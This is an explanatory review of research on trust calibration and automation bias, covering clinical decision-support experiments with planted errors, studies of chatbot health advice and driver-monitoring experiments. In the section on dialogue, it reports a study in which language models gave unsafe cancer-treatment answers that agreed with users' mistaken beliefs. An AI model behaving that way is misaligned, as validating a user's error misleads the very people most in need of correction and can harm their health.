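# Measuring and Calibrating User Trust in Conversational AI Advice

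## Trust, reliance and calibration

Trust calibration is the match between how much a person trusts an assistant and how accurate that assistant is. Researchers in human factors, the study of how people work with machines, began studying it decades ago in factory controls, alarms and navigation systems. The same problem now arises with conversational AI assistants such as ChatGPT, which people ask about their health, money and private lives, often with no way to check the answers. The aim is for people to follow good advice and reject bad advice. Researchers cannot tell whether people do this just by asking them how much they trust the assistant.

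A person with a bad back has already taken paracetamol (acetaminophen in the US) and asks an assistant whether it is safe to add ibuprofen. The assistant says yes. That is right for most healthy adults who keep to the doses on the packet, but it may be badly wrong for someone with a stomach ulcer. The person has no pharmacist at hand and cannot tell from the text whether the reply is sound, but must still decide whether to take the tablet. There are four possible outcomes, because the reply may be right or wrong and the person may follow it or not.

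| | The person follows the advice | The person rejects the advice |
|---|---|---|
| **The advice is right** | Appropriate reliance (pain relief at little risk) | Under-reliance (needless pain) |
| **The advice is wrong** | Over-reliance (a risk of bleeding) | Appropriate reliance (harm avoided) |

Over-reliance is following wrong advice, and under-reliance is rejecting right advice. Both depend on whether the advice was correct, regardless of whether the person's decision was reasonable. Holm, Stanton and Bartlett (2021), in *A New Argument for No-Fault Compensation in Health Care*, imagine a junior doctor in a busy emergency department who consults an AI system about a patient's chest pain, believing that it diagnoses better than the average cardiologist. The system gives one diagnosis a 76% probability and the doctor treats for it, but the patient has a rarer condition for which that treatment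 is dangerous. The doctor has over-relied on the system, yet Holm and colleagues argue that doctors in this position are mostly not negligent. It is sensible to follow an aid that usually performs better than oneself, even though doing so will lead to some over-reliance.

The table also treats all wrong advice as equally bad, although some errors are more harmful than others. *Can I Take Another Dose?* (Kousar, Han and colleagues, 2026) tested eight language models, most of them small or already old, on 230 consumer-style questions about paracetamol and ibuprofen. The models gave the correct verdict on 44.8% to 62.2% of the questions. GPT-4o-mini and Qwen2.5-14B were almost equally accurate, at 54.3% and 53.0%, but GPT-4o-mini approved 48.2% of the prohibited doses and Qwen2.5-14B approved 14.0%. A person who followed every reply would follow wrong advice about as often with either model,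 but would take a prohibited dose more than three times as often with GPT-4o-mini.

Many people, like the person with the bad back, turn to chatbots about their health. In *From Diagnoses to Treatments, Why Americans Use AI Chatbots for Health*, Kikuchi, Pasquini and Yam (2026) surveyed 3,488 US adults in June 2026 and found that 34% use chatbots for at least one of eight health reasons. A quarter of all adults use them to work out what is causing symptoms, and 22% to learn about treatments. In *Americans and AI 2026*, Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues (2026) asked about medical advice as a single item in a February survey and got a lower figure, 20%. They also found that 10% turn to chatbots for emotional support or advice.

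### Trust and reliance

In the June survey, 95% of people who used chatbots for health information called it at least somewhat helpful. That rating measures an attitude and doesn't show what people did with the information. Most research on automation distinguishes attitude from behaviour, largely following *Trust in automation* (Lee and See, 2004). *Trust in automation* defines trust as the attitude that an agent, human or machine, will help a person reach a goal when the situation is uncertain and the person is vulnerable. Reliance is a behaviour, which in this case means taking the tablet.

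Lee and See connect trust to reliance with a model from social psychology. Beliefs about a machine shape a person's attitude towards it, the attitude shapes an intention, and the intention leads to behaviour if circumstances allow. Circumstances often prevent that last step. People leave automation they trust unused because they have no time to engage it, or because engaging it takes more effort than it saves. Someone with a bad back may completely trust an assistant's advice to take ibuprofen and still not take any, because there is none in the house and the shop is a long walk away.

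People can also rely on advice without trusting it. Someone who thinks poorly of chatbots may still take the tablet on a chatbot's advice at three in the morning, when there is nobody else to ask. In the June survey, 21% of adults who were more concerned than excited about the growing use of AI used chatbots for health. This is only weak evidence of reliance without trust, because concern about AI in general differs from distrust of a particular answer.

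Lee and See describe an older experiment in which trust ratings and behavior diverged more sharply. Singh, Molloy and Parasuraman used a "complacency" scale to measure people's general tendency to trust automation, then had them monitor an automated system. When the system's reliability stayed constant, people with high complacency scores detected 53.4% of its failures, while the others detected 18.7%. In that condition, using the scores to predict who would miss more failures would have picked the wrong group.

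### Calibration on average and answer by answer

Lee and See call trust calibrated when it matches what the machine can do. Overtrust exceeds the machine's capabilities, and distrust falls short of them. When an assistant gives thousands of different answers, a person's trust can match its capabilities at two levels. If the assistant is right 80 times in 100, trust matches on average when the person expects about 80 right answers. To match at the level of single answers, the person has to tell the 80 right answers from the 20 wrong ones.

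Confidence that is accurate on average can still be uninformative about individual answers. *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward* (Yona, Geva and Matias, 2026) gives the example of a system that attaches a confidence of 0.6 to every answer and is right 60% of the time. The system is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence is useless for finding the errors. The paper is about the confidence of models, but the point applies equally to people.

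Matching a user's rate of acceptance to an assistant's accuracy can leave the user worse off. Suppose a user follows all 100 answers from an assistant that is right 80 times. That makes 80 cases of appropriate reliance and 20 of over-reliance. A designer then adds a warning that the assistant makes mistakes, and the user starts to reject 20 answers, in effect at random, because the user can't tell which are wrong. The user's rate of acceptance now equals the assistant's accuracy, at 80%. But on average 16 of the rejected answers will be right and 4 will be wrong, so over-reliance falls from 20 cases to 16, under-reliance rises from none to 16, and appropriate reliance drops from 80 cases to 68.

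If the warning had helped the user pick out the 20 wrong answers, the user's reliance would have been appropriate in all 100 cases. An experimenter who counted only how often people followed wrong advice would report an improvement either way.

Acceptance bias is a person's general readiness to accept advice, whether right or wrong. Discrimination is how well the person's acceptance separates right advice from wrong. A warning that only lowers acceptance bias makes people reject all advice more often, including right advice. For them to reject wrong advice selectively, discrimination has to improve. Evaluating a claim that a design "reduces over-reliance" therefore requires knowing which of the two it changed.

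Even on average, people's initial trust in models seems poorly calibrated. *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (2024) found that people's confidence in models' answers was much further from the true accuracy than the models' own confidence was. On multiple-choice questions, this was mainly because people overestimated the models' accuracy. Models have improved a great deal since then, but this narrows the gap only if people's confidence has not risen along with the accuracy.

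### Misuse, disuse and automation bias

Parasuraman and Riley (1997) described similar failures in how people use a machine as a whole. Misuse is overreliance on automation, which can lead people to stop monitoring it properly. Disuse is neglecting or underusing it. Lee and See give an example of each. When an automated navigation system failed on the cruise ship *Royal Majesty*, the crew did not intervene, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before it ran aground. In some paper mills, operators rejected automated controllers and lost much of their potential benefit.

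Disuse is often understandable. Parasuraman and Riley attribute much of it to false alarms, which they trace to designers who forget how rare the danger is. Suppose that 10 of every 1,000 prescriptions contain a dangerous combination of drugs, and that an alert system catches all 10 but also flags 5% of the safe prescriptions. It would produce about 50 false alarms, so five in six alerts would be wrong even though the system classifies 95% of prescriptions correctly. A doctor who learns to click past the alerts is right to dismiss the false ones, but under-relies on the system when the danger is real.

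A narrower term, automation bias, means that people let automated cues replace their own careful looking and thinking. This is the standard definition, which Lyell, Magrabi and colleagues (2017) use in *Automation bias in electronic prescribing*. It leads to two kinds of error. In a commission error, the person follows wrong advice, for instance by taking the ibuprofen after the assistant mistakenly says yes. In an omission error, the person misses a problem because the aid did not mention it. Suppose the assistant is right about ibuprofen, but the person is also taking a cold remedy that contains more paracetamol. The reply doesn't mention this, and the person doesn't read the packet, which they would normally have done.

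Omission errors have no cell in the four-outcome table because there was no wrong advice to follow or reject. Researchers have to count them separately, which they can do only when they know what the aid should have mentioned. In many experiments, they know because they planted the error themselves.

Laziness does not explain every case in which people follow wrong advice. Lyell and colleagues cite experiments in which some people looked at all the information they needed and still followed the wrong advice, an effect called "looking but not seeing". Giving people the means to check advice therefore does not guarantee that they will catch its errors.

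### Dialogue compared with alarms and scores

All these concepts come from work on aids that did one job, such as firing an alert or producing a numerical risk score. A conversational assistant, by contrast, runs on a large language model, a program trained on enormous amounts of text to predict which words come next and then trained further to give useful replies. Such a model can write as smoothly and confidently about an obscure drug as about a common one, because it can reproduce the patterns of language without having the facts. When a fact is missing, the model may produce a hallucination, a false statement presented as fact.

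Yona and colleagues argue that developers have reduced factual errors mostly by getting more facts into the models, and much less by improving the models' ability to detect the limits of their knowledge. In the studies they review, a model's confidence typically ranks a right answer above a wrong one 70% to 85% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. If the model's own signals separate right answers from wrong ones this imperfectly, a reader who sees only the finished prose will find it hard to tell them apart.

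Doctors can learn how far to trust an alert because its wording is always the same, but a chatbot's wording changes from one reply to the next. *Curbside Chatbots* (2026) gave 41 models the same clinical information as if it came from a clinician, a caregiver or the patient. Many of the models gave clinicians something like a colleague's consultation and gave lay people hedged, simplified advice. A cautious tone may therefore depend more on who is asking than on how doubtful the answer is, and users who take caution as a sign of error will sometimes reject good advice.

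The content of an assistant's advice also depends on the user. In 1,272 test conversations about cancer treatment with 14 models, *Validation Bias in Large Language Model Responses to Cancer Treatment Queries* (2026) found that the rate of unsafe responses nearly tripled when the question contained a mistaken belief. The people who most need correcting may therefore get the worst advice, and that advice will agree with what they already think.

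Whether advice suits a user also depends on what the user leaves out. S. Shyam Sundar, who studies media effects at Penn State, describes chatbot replies as "hyper-specific to your particular question" in McVerry (2026), *Chatty chatbots can mislead users, but verification tools help, researchers find*. Such replies feel tailored but may not fit the user's circumstances. Roy Chowdhury and Garimella (2026), in *How Safe Is ChatGPT Health Advice?*, collected 15,555 real health conversations from users in India, Nigeria, Brazil and Pakistan, and had another AI model rate the safety of the replies. Judging each conversation in isolation, the model rated most as safe and roughly one in five as high-risk. When it also received what the same user had revealed in earlier conversations, it rated about one in four of the "safe" conversations as unsafe for that person. The study has only a model's ratings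 of risk and no record of actual harm, but its results closely fit the ulcer case, where the same "yes" can be right for one person and wrong for another.

Unlike an alarm, a conversational assistant can be questioned. *Signals, Evidence, and Context* (Biswas and Lin, 2026) found that users questioned or disputed the answer in 28.7% of 368,644 replies to checkable claims or recommendations by assistants. The transcripts do not show whether the doubts were justified, or what the users who raised none did after the conversation. When a user asks "are you sure?", the answer also comes from the system that made the claim.

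A general assistant has no fixed list of tasks, so it has no single accuracy for trust to match. Roy Chowdhury and Garimella rated 8% to 12% of conversations about general health information as high-risk, compared with 33% to 48% of those about symptoms or the care of a condition. Trust in such an assistant therefore needs what Lee and See call functional specificity, meaning that it varies with the particular function the machine is performing. Someone who has had fifty sound answers about vitamins has learned little about how well the assistant answers questions about chest pain. A hospital can audit its drug alerts and tell its doctors how often the alerts are wrong, but nobody can give a person asking about a bad back an equivalent figure for that question. This is why the clearest measurements of reliance come from narrower aids, where the experimenters knew the right answer beforehand.

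## Planted errors in clinical decision support

A planted error is wrong advice that an experimenter inserts to see whether people follow it. Medical researchers use planted errors to test decision support, software that suggests diagnoses to doctors or warns them about prescriptions. Because the experimenter knows where the errors are, they can count how many people accepted them. This is hard to do with real software errors, which are unpredictable and often go unnoticed.

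The full design has four steps. The experimenter collects cases with known answers. Participants first work through cases in which the advice is always right, which gives them some reason to trust it. The experimenter then mixes in wrong advice. Participants also judge the same or similar cases without advice, which shows how many mistakes they make alone. Many experiments skip this unaided comparison, so their results are easy to misread.

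### The mammography experiment

In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch, Chen and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, the standard scale for classifying findings in breast images. With each mammogram, the radiologists saw a category that the experimenters had chosen but presented as an AI system's suggestion. The suggested category was right for the first 10 mammograms and wrong for 12 of the next 40.

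| Radiologists | Number | Correct ratings, right suggestion | Correct ratings, wrong suggestion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 11 | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 11 | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 5 | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The very experienced radiologists had worked for more than 15 years on average, according to *AI Bias May Impair Radiologist Accuracy on Mammogram* (2023), a press release from RSNA, the radiological society that published the study. Even they rated fewer than half of the mammograms correctly when the AI's suggestion was wrong.

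The column for right suggestions also shows some under-reliance, because any radiologist who gave a wrong rating there had rejected correct advice. All three groups did this nearly one time in five. Experience made almost no difference to that rate, but it more than doubled the rate of correct ratings when the suggestion was wrong. This suggests that the most experienced radiologists were better at telling right suggestions from wrong ones, since if they had only been less inclined to accept suggestions, they would also have rejected more of the right ones. This interpretation is tentative because that group had only five people.

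Over-reliance is harder to count, because a radiologist who gives a wrong rating after a wrong suggestion may have chosen a different wrong category or made the same mistake independently. Cases where the suggestion overstated the danger provide better evidence of its influence, since inexperienced radiologists were significantly more likely than the other two groups to follow it and rate the danger too high.

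### What the unaided comparison adds

Dratsch and colleagues compared ratings made with correct and incorrect suggestions, but had none made without suggestions. The 60-point gap for inexperienced radiologists therefore combines the benefit of correct suggestions with the harm of incorrect ones. If these radiologists would have rated 55% of the mammograms correctly on their own, correct suggestions raised their accuracy by about 25 points and incorrect ones lowered it by about 35. If they would have rated only 30% correctly, incorrect suggestions lowered their accuracy by just 10 points, and most of the gap is the benefit of correct suggestions.

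In July 2026, the radiology news site AuntMinnie reported on a study led by Yan Chen at the University of Nottingham (*Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography*). Ten readers interpreted 60 cases alone, then read them again six weeks later with a commercial AI tool. The researchers did not need to invent errors, because the tool had missed 14 cancers in the set and marked 14 cases that were not cancer. On the cancers that the tool missed, the readers' median sensitivity (the share of cancers they caught) fell from 71% alone to 39% with the tool.

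The false marks had the opposite effect. Readers correctly cleared a median of 39% of the wrongly marked cases with the tool, compared with 21% when working alone. The low unaided figure shows that the images the software got wrong were hard for people too. Without it, the 39% would look like severe automation bias. It isn't clear why readers did better with the tool. It gave each mark a suspicion score out of 100, and a low score may have reassured them. They may also have benefited from practice, since they always read the cases alone first.

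Some recent studies still ignore this problem when they count errors. *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates* (2026) gave trainee radiologists wrong suggestions about breast images and scored every response that matched the suggestion as automation bias, even if the trainee would have given the same answer without it.

Even when doctors do worse with wrong advice than with no advice, automation may have little to do with it. Sánchez (2026), in *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, describes an experiment that gave doctors the same wrong advice, presented as coming from either an AI system or a human expert. The advice reduced their accuracy by a similar amount in both cases. Some of what researchers call automation bias may be the ordinary tendency to defer to advice when unsure.

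### Professional experience

The unaided comparison also matters for interpreting the effect of experience. Dratsch's very experienced radiologists may have been better at resisting wrong suggestions, or they may have been better at reading mammograms and so needed suggestions less.

*Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography* helps to separate these explanations. Nine readers looked for aneurysms (bulges in blood vessels) in 20 brain scans, once with AI and once without. On the scans where the AI raised false alarms, all three experience groups performed about equally well without AI, rating 60% to 63% as unremarkable. With the AI's false marks, that figure fell to 23% among inexperienced readers and 47% among moderately experienced ones, but stayed at 63% among the very experienced.

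The groups performed equally well without the software, so better unaided performance cannot explain why the experienced readers resisted its false alarms. But each group had only three people, and these results concern false alarms, whereas the larger danger in Chen's study was that readers overlooked something because the software had not marked it.

### Silent software and false alerts in prescribing

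Lyell and colleagues tested both missed dangers and false alerts in an experiment on electronic prescribing, which also included an unaided comparison. They asked 120 Australian medical students in the last two years of their degree to prescribe for nine fictional patients. Each patient's list of medicines included one that was dangerous for that patient. For three patients, the software flagged the dangerous medicine. For another three, it missed the dangerous medicine and flagged a safe one. For the remaining three, it gave no alerts, and the students knew that it was not checking.

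The students watched a video of the alerts working properly instead of starting with a run of correct advice. They also read that early tests had found the alerts highly accurate but occasionally wrong. The researchers told them to always double-check, and they could consult a standard drug reference on screen.

| | No alerts | Right alerts | Wrong alerts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missed the dangerous medicine | 49.1% | 8.3% | 77.8% |
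| Left out a safe medicine | 7.4% | 5.3% | 64.3% |

When the software failed to warn of a danger, the students missed 78 of every 100 dangerous medicines. They missed 49 without the software, so the faulty software accounts for about 29 of the 78. Without the unaided scenarios for comparison, all 78 would have been attributed to the software. Students rarely left out a safe medicine without prompting, so nearly all of the 64.3% error rate with false alerts is due to the alerts.

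The same figures give a rough idea of discrimination, or how well students told correct alerts from false ones. Students were 41 points more likely to leave out a dangerous medicine when an alert flagged it, and 57 points more likely to leave out a safe one. The first figure had less room to rise because students already caught half of the dangerous medicines without an alert. They obeyed 92% of correct alerts and 64% of false ones, even though they had the means to check the alerts in front of them.

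Whenever the software gave no warning about a dangerous medicine, it also raised a false alarm about another medicine on the same list. A student who removed the flagged medicine may have felt that the problem was solved and stopped looking, so the missing warnings alone might have led to fewer than 29 extra misses.

Compared with no alerts, correct alerts in the study reduced total prescribing errors by 58.8%, and incorrect alerts increased them by 86.6%. Commentators sometimes leave out the comparison with no alerts when they quote these figures. Nguyen (2024), in *ChatGPT in Medical Education*, reports them as error rates, which would mean that students were wrong more than half the time even with correct alerts.

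Lyell and colleagues also expected people to rely more on the software when tasks were harder. They included 17 pieces of information instead of six in some scenarios, and interrupted students during others to have them calculate a dose. Neither change affected automation bias. With wrong alerts, students missed 79.2% of the dangerous medicines in the simple scenarios and 75.0% in the complex ones. But the complex scenarios may not have been much harder, since students working without the software missed 45.8% of the dangerous medicines in the simple scenarios and 48.3% in the complex ones. The result is therefore weak evidence about difficult tasks.

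In a later analysis of the same experiment, Lyell, Coiera and Magrabi found that the students checked less when the software was helping, and that when its alerts were wrong, students who checked less made more errors. This is a correlation, and weaker students may both check less and make more errors.

### Doctors and language models

Researchers have since planted errors in the written advice of language models. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a randomised trial of 44 doctors in Pakistan in 2025. All had completed a 20-hour course on AI that covered how to evaluate a model's output critically. Each doctor had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could choose whether to consult ChatGPT-4o's recommendations. Half of the doctors received the recommendations unaltered. For the other half, the experimenters put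 errors into the recommendations for three of the six cases.

Examiners scored the doctors' reasoning without knowing which group each doctor was in. Doctors given unaltered advice averaged 84.9% for reasoning, and their leading diagnosis was right in 90.5% of cases. Doctors given advice with planted errors averaged 73.3%, and their leading diagnosis was right in 76.1% of cases. These averages include the three cases in which both groups received sound advice. If the whole difference came from the other three, the gap in those cases was about twice as large, or roughly 23 percentage points in reasoning and 29 in the leading diagnosis.

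The trial had no group without advice, so the cause of the loss is uncertain. A doctor who rejected every planted error and used personal knowledge instead would probably still score lower than one given the right answer. That shortfall would count as automation bias, even though the doctor was right to reject the advice. Some doctors surely followed the errors, but the 11.6-point difference cannot show how many.

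As Sánchez points out, every doctor in the trial had taken the course, so there was no untrained group to compare them with. The result therefore doesn't show that training is useless, but it is consistent with earlier research. Lyell and colleagues report that earlier attempts to reduce automation bias by exposing people to failures, teaching them about the bias or prompting them to check had little success.

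Doctors also fail to use good advice from language models. In *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (2024), Goh, Gallo and colleagues randomly assigned 50 doctors to work through difficult written cases with their usual resources, either alone or with GPT-4 as well. Sánchez reports median scores of 76% with the model and 74% without it, while GPT-4 alone scored 92%. The trial did not measure why doctors using GPT-4 scored lower than the model alone. They may have dismissed correct suggestions that contradicted their first impression, or they may have asked poor questions and never seen the model's best answer.

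An earlier study, *ChatGPT Influence on Medical Decision-Making, Bias, and Equity* (Goh, Bunning and colleagues, 2023), had a more favourable result. In it, 50 US doctors watched a video of an actor playing a patient with chest pain and answered four questions about the case. They then consulted GPT-4 and could change their answers. Scores rose from 47% to 65% among doctors who saw one actor, and from 63% to 80% among those who saw another. The doctors were willing to take advice, but the gain is not evidence that they could tell good advice from bad, because people who accept all advice also improve when most of it is good.

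### A chatbot in working clinics

All of these doctors were judging cases on a screen, not treating real patients. Tao, Zhou and colleagues (2026) ran a randomised trial in two busy hospitals in western China, reported in *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions*. It included 111 specialists and 2,069 participants, mostly patients and some carers. Before the appointment, two-thirds of the participants talked to PreA, a chatbot that took a medical history and wrote a report with possible diagnoses and suggested tests. The specialist read the report for about 15 seconds on average before seeing the patient.

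If the specialists had been copying the chatbot, their notes on these patients should have differed from their notes on the others. Tao and colleagues tried to tell the two sets apart with a statistical classifier, which did little better than chance. They also found no significant difference in history-taking, examination, diagnosis, tests or treatment, each considered separately. They call this compelling evidence that the doctors did not directly adopt the chatbot's content.

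That seems right about copying, though the researchers had also made copying difficult by showing the report on the patient's own phone so that doctors could not paste it into their notes. The result is much weaker evidence about whether doctors relied on the report. A specialist could accept a suggested diagnosis and write it up in the usual style, and the notes would look normal. In a sample of cases, the diagnosis in the notes agreed with the chatbot's report 66.7% of the time, and most of the remaining notes were blank. Agreement that high could mean that the doctors followed the chatbot or that both were right, and the trial cannot distinguish the two because it included no planted errors.

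The reports do seem to have influenced the doctors. Consultations lasted about three minutes for patients who used the chatbot by themselves, 28.7% shorter than for patients who did not use it. Almost two-thirds of the specialists called the chatbot useful for making decisions, and most of those named its preliminary diagnoses among its most valuable features. The doctors may have saved time by skipping questions the chatbot had already asked, which is a sensible form of reliance if it recorded the answers correctly.

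### Members of the public

People at home don't have years of clinical training to check a chatbot's advice against. In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026) asked 1,298 UK adults to imagine having the symptoms described in written scenarios. The participants had to say what kind of care they needed and name the conditions they thought relevant. Some used one of three language models from 2024 (GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+). A control group used whatever they would normally use, mostly a search engine or a trusted site such as the National Health Service's.

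When the researchers gave the models the full scenarios directly, the models named a relevant condition 94.9% of the time. Participants who used the same models did so less than 34.5% of the time. The control group's odds of naming a relevant condition were 1.76 times those of participants who used the models. The groups did not differ significantly on what kind of care to seek.

In the conversation logs, the models mentioned a relevant condition in only 66% to 73% of conversations, so about a quarter of the correct answers were lost before the user could trust or distrust them. Users often gave too little information. In 16 of 30 conversations that the researchers read closely, the first message left out part of what the model needed, and the user added more symptoms later in only seven of those. Sometimes the model was at fault. Two users described the symptoms of a brain haemorrhage in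 very similar words, but one was told to seek emergency care and the other to lie down in a dark room.

An even larger loss came afterwards, when users left correct suggestions out of their final answers. More trust would not have solved this problem, even though it looks like under-reliance. The models suggested an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, and only 34.0% of these were right. Of the conditions users finally listed, 38.7% were right, which was barely better. Users who copied down every suggestion would have scored higher, because the researchers counted an answer as correct if any condition in it was relevant, but they would have been no better at telling right suggestions from wrong ones.

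A planted-error experiment would not have detected the first of these losses, because its participants all receive finished advice written by someone who knows the whole case. Newer models may be better at asking for missing symptoms, but Bean and colleagues caution that higher scores on medical tests may not carry over to conversations with real users. Even their simulated patients, played by another language model, did much better than people and gave little indication of which scenarios people would find hard.

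### From clinical aids to dialogue

Experiments on chatbots, like experiments on alerts, need known right answers and an unaided comparison group. In studies of the public, "unaided" should probably mean having no chatbot but being free to search the web, as in Bean's control group. Someone with a worrying symptom and no chatbot will usually search the web, so a chatbot that beats guesswork may still leave that person worse off than searching would.

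The rates at which people follow planted errors do not carry over easily to clinical use. Wrong advice made up 30% of the main set in Dratsch's experiment, a third of the scenarios in Lyell's, and half of the cases for the doctors in Pakistan who received planted errors. Sánchez notes that the error rate in Dratsch's study is far higher than that of systems in clinical use. Frequent errors could make participants suspicious, so the experiments may understate how readily people follow a rare one. Lyell and colleagues cite research in which more accurate automation left people less able to catch its failures. Rare errors can still do less harm in total, even if people follow more of them. For example, if people followed 80% of the errors when 30 answers in 100 were wrong, they would make 24 mistakes, compared with about two if they followed 95% when two in 100 were wrong.

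Evidence from practice is more limited and more mixed. *Black Box Warning*, an article on language models in infectious disease medicine, cites a study in which software wrongly diagnosed atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat, from heart tracings, and clinicians accepted the wrong diagnosis in a quarter of cases. Sánchez reports on a trial of more than 100,000 women in Sweden's breast-screening programme. Screening with AI support caught 80.5% of cancers, compared with 73.8% for standard reading by two radiologists, and both methods correctly cleared 98.5% of women without cancer. The screening process as a whole therefore discriminated better between women with and without cancer, but these figures don't show how radiologists treated the AI's individual mistakes.

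Planted errors are also hard to combine with follow-up questions. The radiologists in Dratsch's study could not ask for the reason behind a category. In the 2023 chest-pain study, doctors could ask GPT-4 follow-up questions on two of their four questions, and some challenged it about why it had left out a particular class of heart drug.

Fixed text gives every participant the same error but rules out follow-up questions. A live model can answer them, but it may correct the planted error for one participant and defend it to another, so they no longer receive the same advice. Most researchers have chosen the more controlled approach. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* (2026), which tested a voice assistant during live simulated appointments, notes that most randomised studies of diagnostic support from language models have used static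 written cases or structured tasks.

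## Monitoring and takeover in driver assistance

Driving researchers infer trust from a continuous record of where drivers using automation look, where their hands are and how many seconds pass before they brake or steer. By comparison, a radiologist in a planted-error experiment gives one rating per image. Driving researchers also stage failures that the car does not announce, so the driver has to notice the problem without help.

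The experiments mostly involve two kinds of automation. With partial automation (Level 2), the car steers, accelerates and brakes, but the driver must watch the road all the time. With conditional automation (Level 3), drivers may do something else but have to take over when the car signals them to.

### Where drivers look

*Keep Your Scanners Peeled* (Hergeth et al., 2016) tested whether eye movements could replace questionnaires as a measure of trust. In a simulator, 35 drivers worked on a visually demanding task while the car drove itself. An eye tracker recorded how often they looked up to check on the automation. Drivers who reported more trust checked less often, and those whose trust grew during the session also checked less over time.

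*Gaze behaviour and electrodermal activity* similarly found that the more people said they trusted the car, the less they watched the road and the lower their electrodermal activity (skin conductance, which rises with arousal). Unlike a questionnaire, neither measure interrupts the drive, so researchers can follow trust from moment to moment.

Looking away from the road is a form of reliance, and researchers infer trust from it. It isn't necessarily a mistake, since Level 3 automation is designed to let drivers look away. It becomes over-reliance only if the car makes an error that the driver would have caught by watching. The average time spent watching the road therefore resembles acceptance bias. A reminder can raise that average without making drivers better at noticing when they need to take over.

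Behaviour also depends on things other than trust. In *Dissociation of subjective and objective measures of trust in vehicle automation*, Petkac, Sato and colleagues (2025) coded how high 25 drivers held their hands on the steering wheel, treating higher hands as a sign of lower trust. All the drivers used the same simulator, but some were told to supervise the car, while others were told it would handle everything unless it signalled that it needed help. The supervising group appeared to trust the car less by this measure, and Petkac and colleagues conclude that questionnaires may not fully measure trust. But the supervising group had also been told to keep their hands on the wheel, so their hand positions may show only that they followed instructions.

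Drivers can also learn to satisfy a car's attention checks without paying constant attention. In *Finding windows of opportunity*, Gershon, Haus and colleagues (2025) followed 14 people during their first month with Tesla's Autopilot, a partial automation system. At the time, Autopilot checked for attention only by sensing force on the steering wheel, according to *Drivers quickly learn to skirt limits set by partial automation systems*, from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, a US research body. The drivers learned the sequence of reminders and found gaps in which they could do other things. Researchers can infer less about trust from a behaviour that the car enforces.

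Reminders matter because drivers' attention declines in real traffic. In *Behavior change associated with using partial automation among three samples of drivers*, a four-week field trial, drivers paid less attention to the road when using partial automation than when driving manually. Two of the three groups became more distracted over time, and the third was highly distracted throughout.

### Looking at the obstacle and hitting it

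Even a driver who is watching the road may not act. In three experiments on a Swedish test track, 106 Volvo employees supervised a car that drove itself behind another vehicle. After the car had driven almost faultlessly for half an hour, the vehicle in front swerved to reveal a stationary dummy car or a full garbage bag about three seconds ahead. In two of the experiments the test car did not brake, and 21 of the 76 drivers in those two hit the obstacle even though they had looked at it.

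In the last experiment, 60 drivers took a half-hour class that explicitly covered the car's failure to detect objects on the road, and the car reminded them to look ahead if they were inattentive. Sixteen still crashed. Nine of the 30 drivers who had to keep their hands on the wheel crashed, compared with seven of the 30 who did not have to. *Driver conflict response during supervised automation* (Pipkorn, Victor and colleagues, 2021) analysed all 76 drivers and also found that the hands-on-wheel requirement did not change how they responded.

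Afterwards, many of those who crashed said they had expected the car to deal with the obstacle, or had realised too late that it would not. One driver had been about to steer but "thought the car would steer away from the bag". Attention still mattered somewhat, as 38% of the drivers who crashed in the last experiment had glanced away in the final five seconds, compared with 7% of those who did not crash. But most of those who crashed had kept their eyes ahead then and still hadn't acted in time.

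Drivers who crashed rated their trust in the car at 6.2 out of 7 on average, and the others rated theirs at 3.8. They gave these ratings after the event, so a driver who had just intervened to avoid a crash might have rated the car lower for that reason. *Out-of-the-loop crash prediction* (2019) avoids this problem by using behaviour recorded before the obstacle appeared. Among 54 of the drivers, it found three patterns of behaviour associated with crashing.

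These two experiments cannot show how well drivers could tell which situations the car could handle, because every driver faced an obstacle that required action. The first experiment gives a rough idea of how often drivers take over unnecessarily. In that experiment the car braked by itself, but six of 30 drivers still steered away, only one of them before the braking began. Those 30 drivers had received much vaguer instructions than the other 76, so the two groups can't be compared fairly.

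In related experiments, a more highly automated car asked drivers to take over before they reached the same kind of obstacle, and nobody crashed. The drivers who crashed on the test track needed to know that the car was not going to act, so their crashes don't show that people are incapable of taking over after a long automated drive.

When automation fails without warning, the driver's response depends partly on how obvious the failure is. In *Predicting takeover response to silent automated vehicle failures*, Mole, Pekkanen and colleagues (2020) studied steering failures of this kind. Drivers' response times depended on how severe the failure was and how mentally occupied they were. A model based on these results predicts high rates of unsafe outcomes in plausible failures.

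### What drivers learn beforehand

Researchers can also influence drivers' trust before the drive begins. In one simulator experiment, 40 drivers received introductory information designed to raise or lower their trust in a Level 3 car. During a 17-minute motorway drive, each had to take over once to avoid a collision. Drivers given the trust-raising information watched the road less and took over 1.15 seconds later on average than the other group. Six of them hit the obstacle, compared with none in the other group.

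The drive also included two harmless situations in which taking over was optional, which could have shown whether the more wary drivers took over needlessly. The published summary reports that the trust-promoted group had 3.65 to 5 times the odds of overruling the car in these situations. This is the opposite of what one would expect and may be an error in the write-up. The experiment is good evidence that a flattering introduction can cause over-reliance, but it remains unclear whether a discouraging one causes needless takeovers.

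In the dissertation *Changes in motivational and higher level cognitive processes*, Beggiato studied how an initial description of adaptive cruise control affected drivers over several drives. Adaptive cruise control keeps a set speed and distance from the car ahead but cannot handle every situation. Three groups of 17 drivers read different descriptions of the system, then drove the same 56-kilometre simulated route three times within six weeks.

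| Description | Trust over the three drives |
|---|---|
| Correct | Rose steadily |
| Idealised, leaving out problems that did occur | Fell steadily and did not recover |
| Over-critical, adding problems that never occurred | Started lower, then rose |

The drivers had a side task throughout, and Beggiato used how much of it they did as a sign of how alert they were to trouble. Correctly informed drivers did less of it as they approached situations the system might not handle. Drivers given the idealised description did the same only after the system had failed unexpectedly once. This is better evidence of discrimination than total time watching the road, because the correctly informed drivers paid more attention where they were likely to need it and otherwise carried on with the task.

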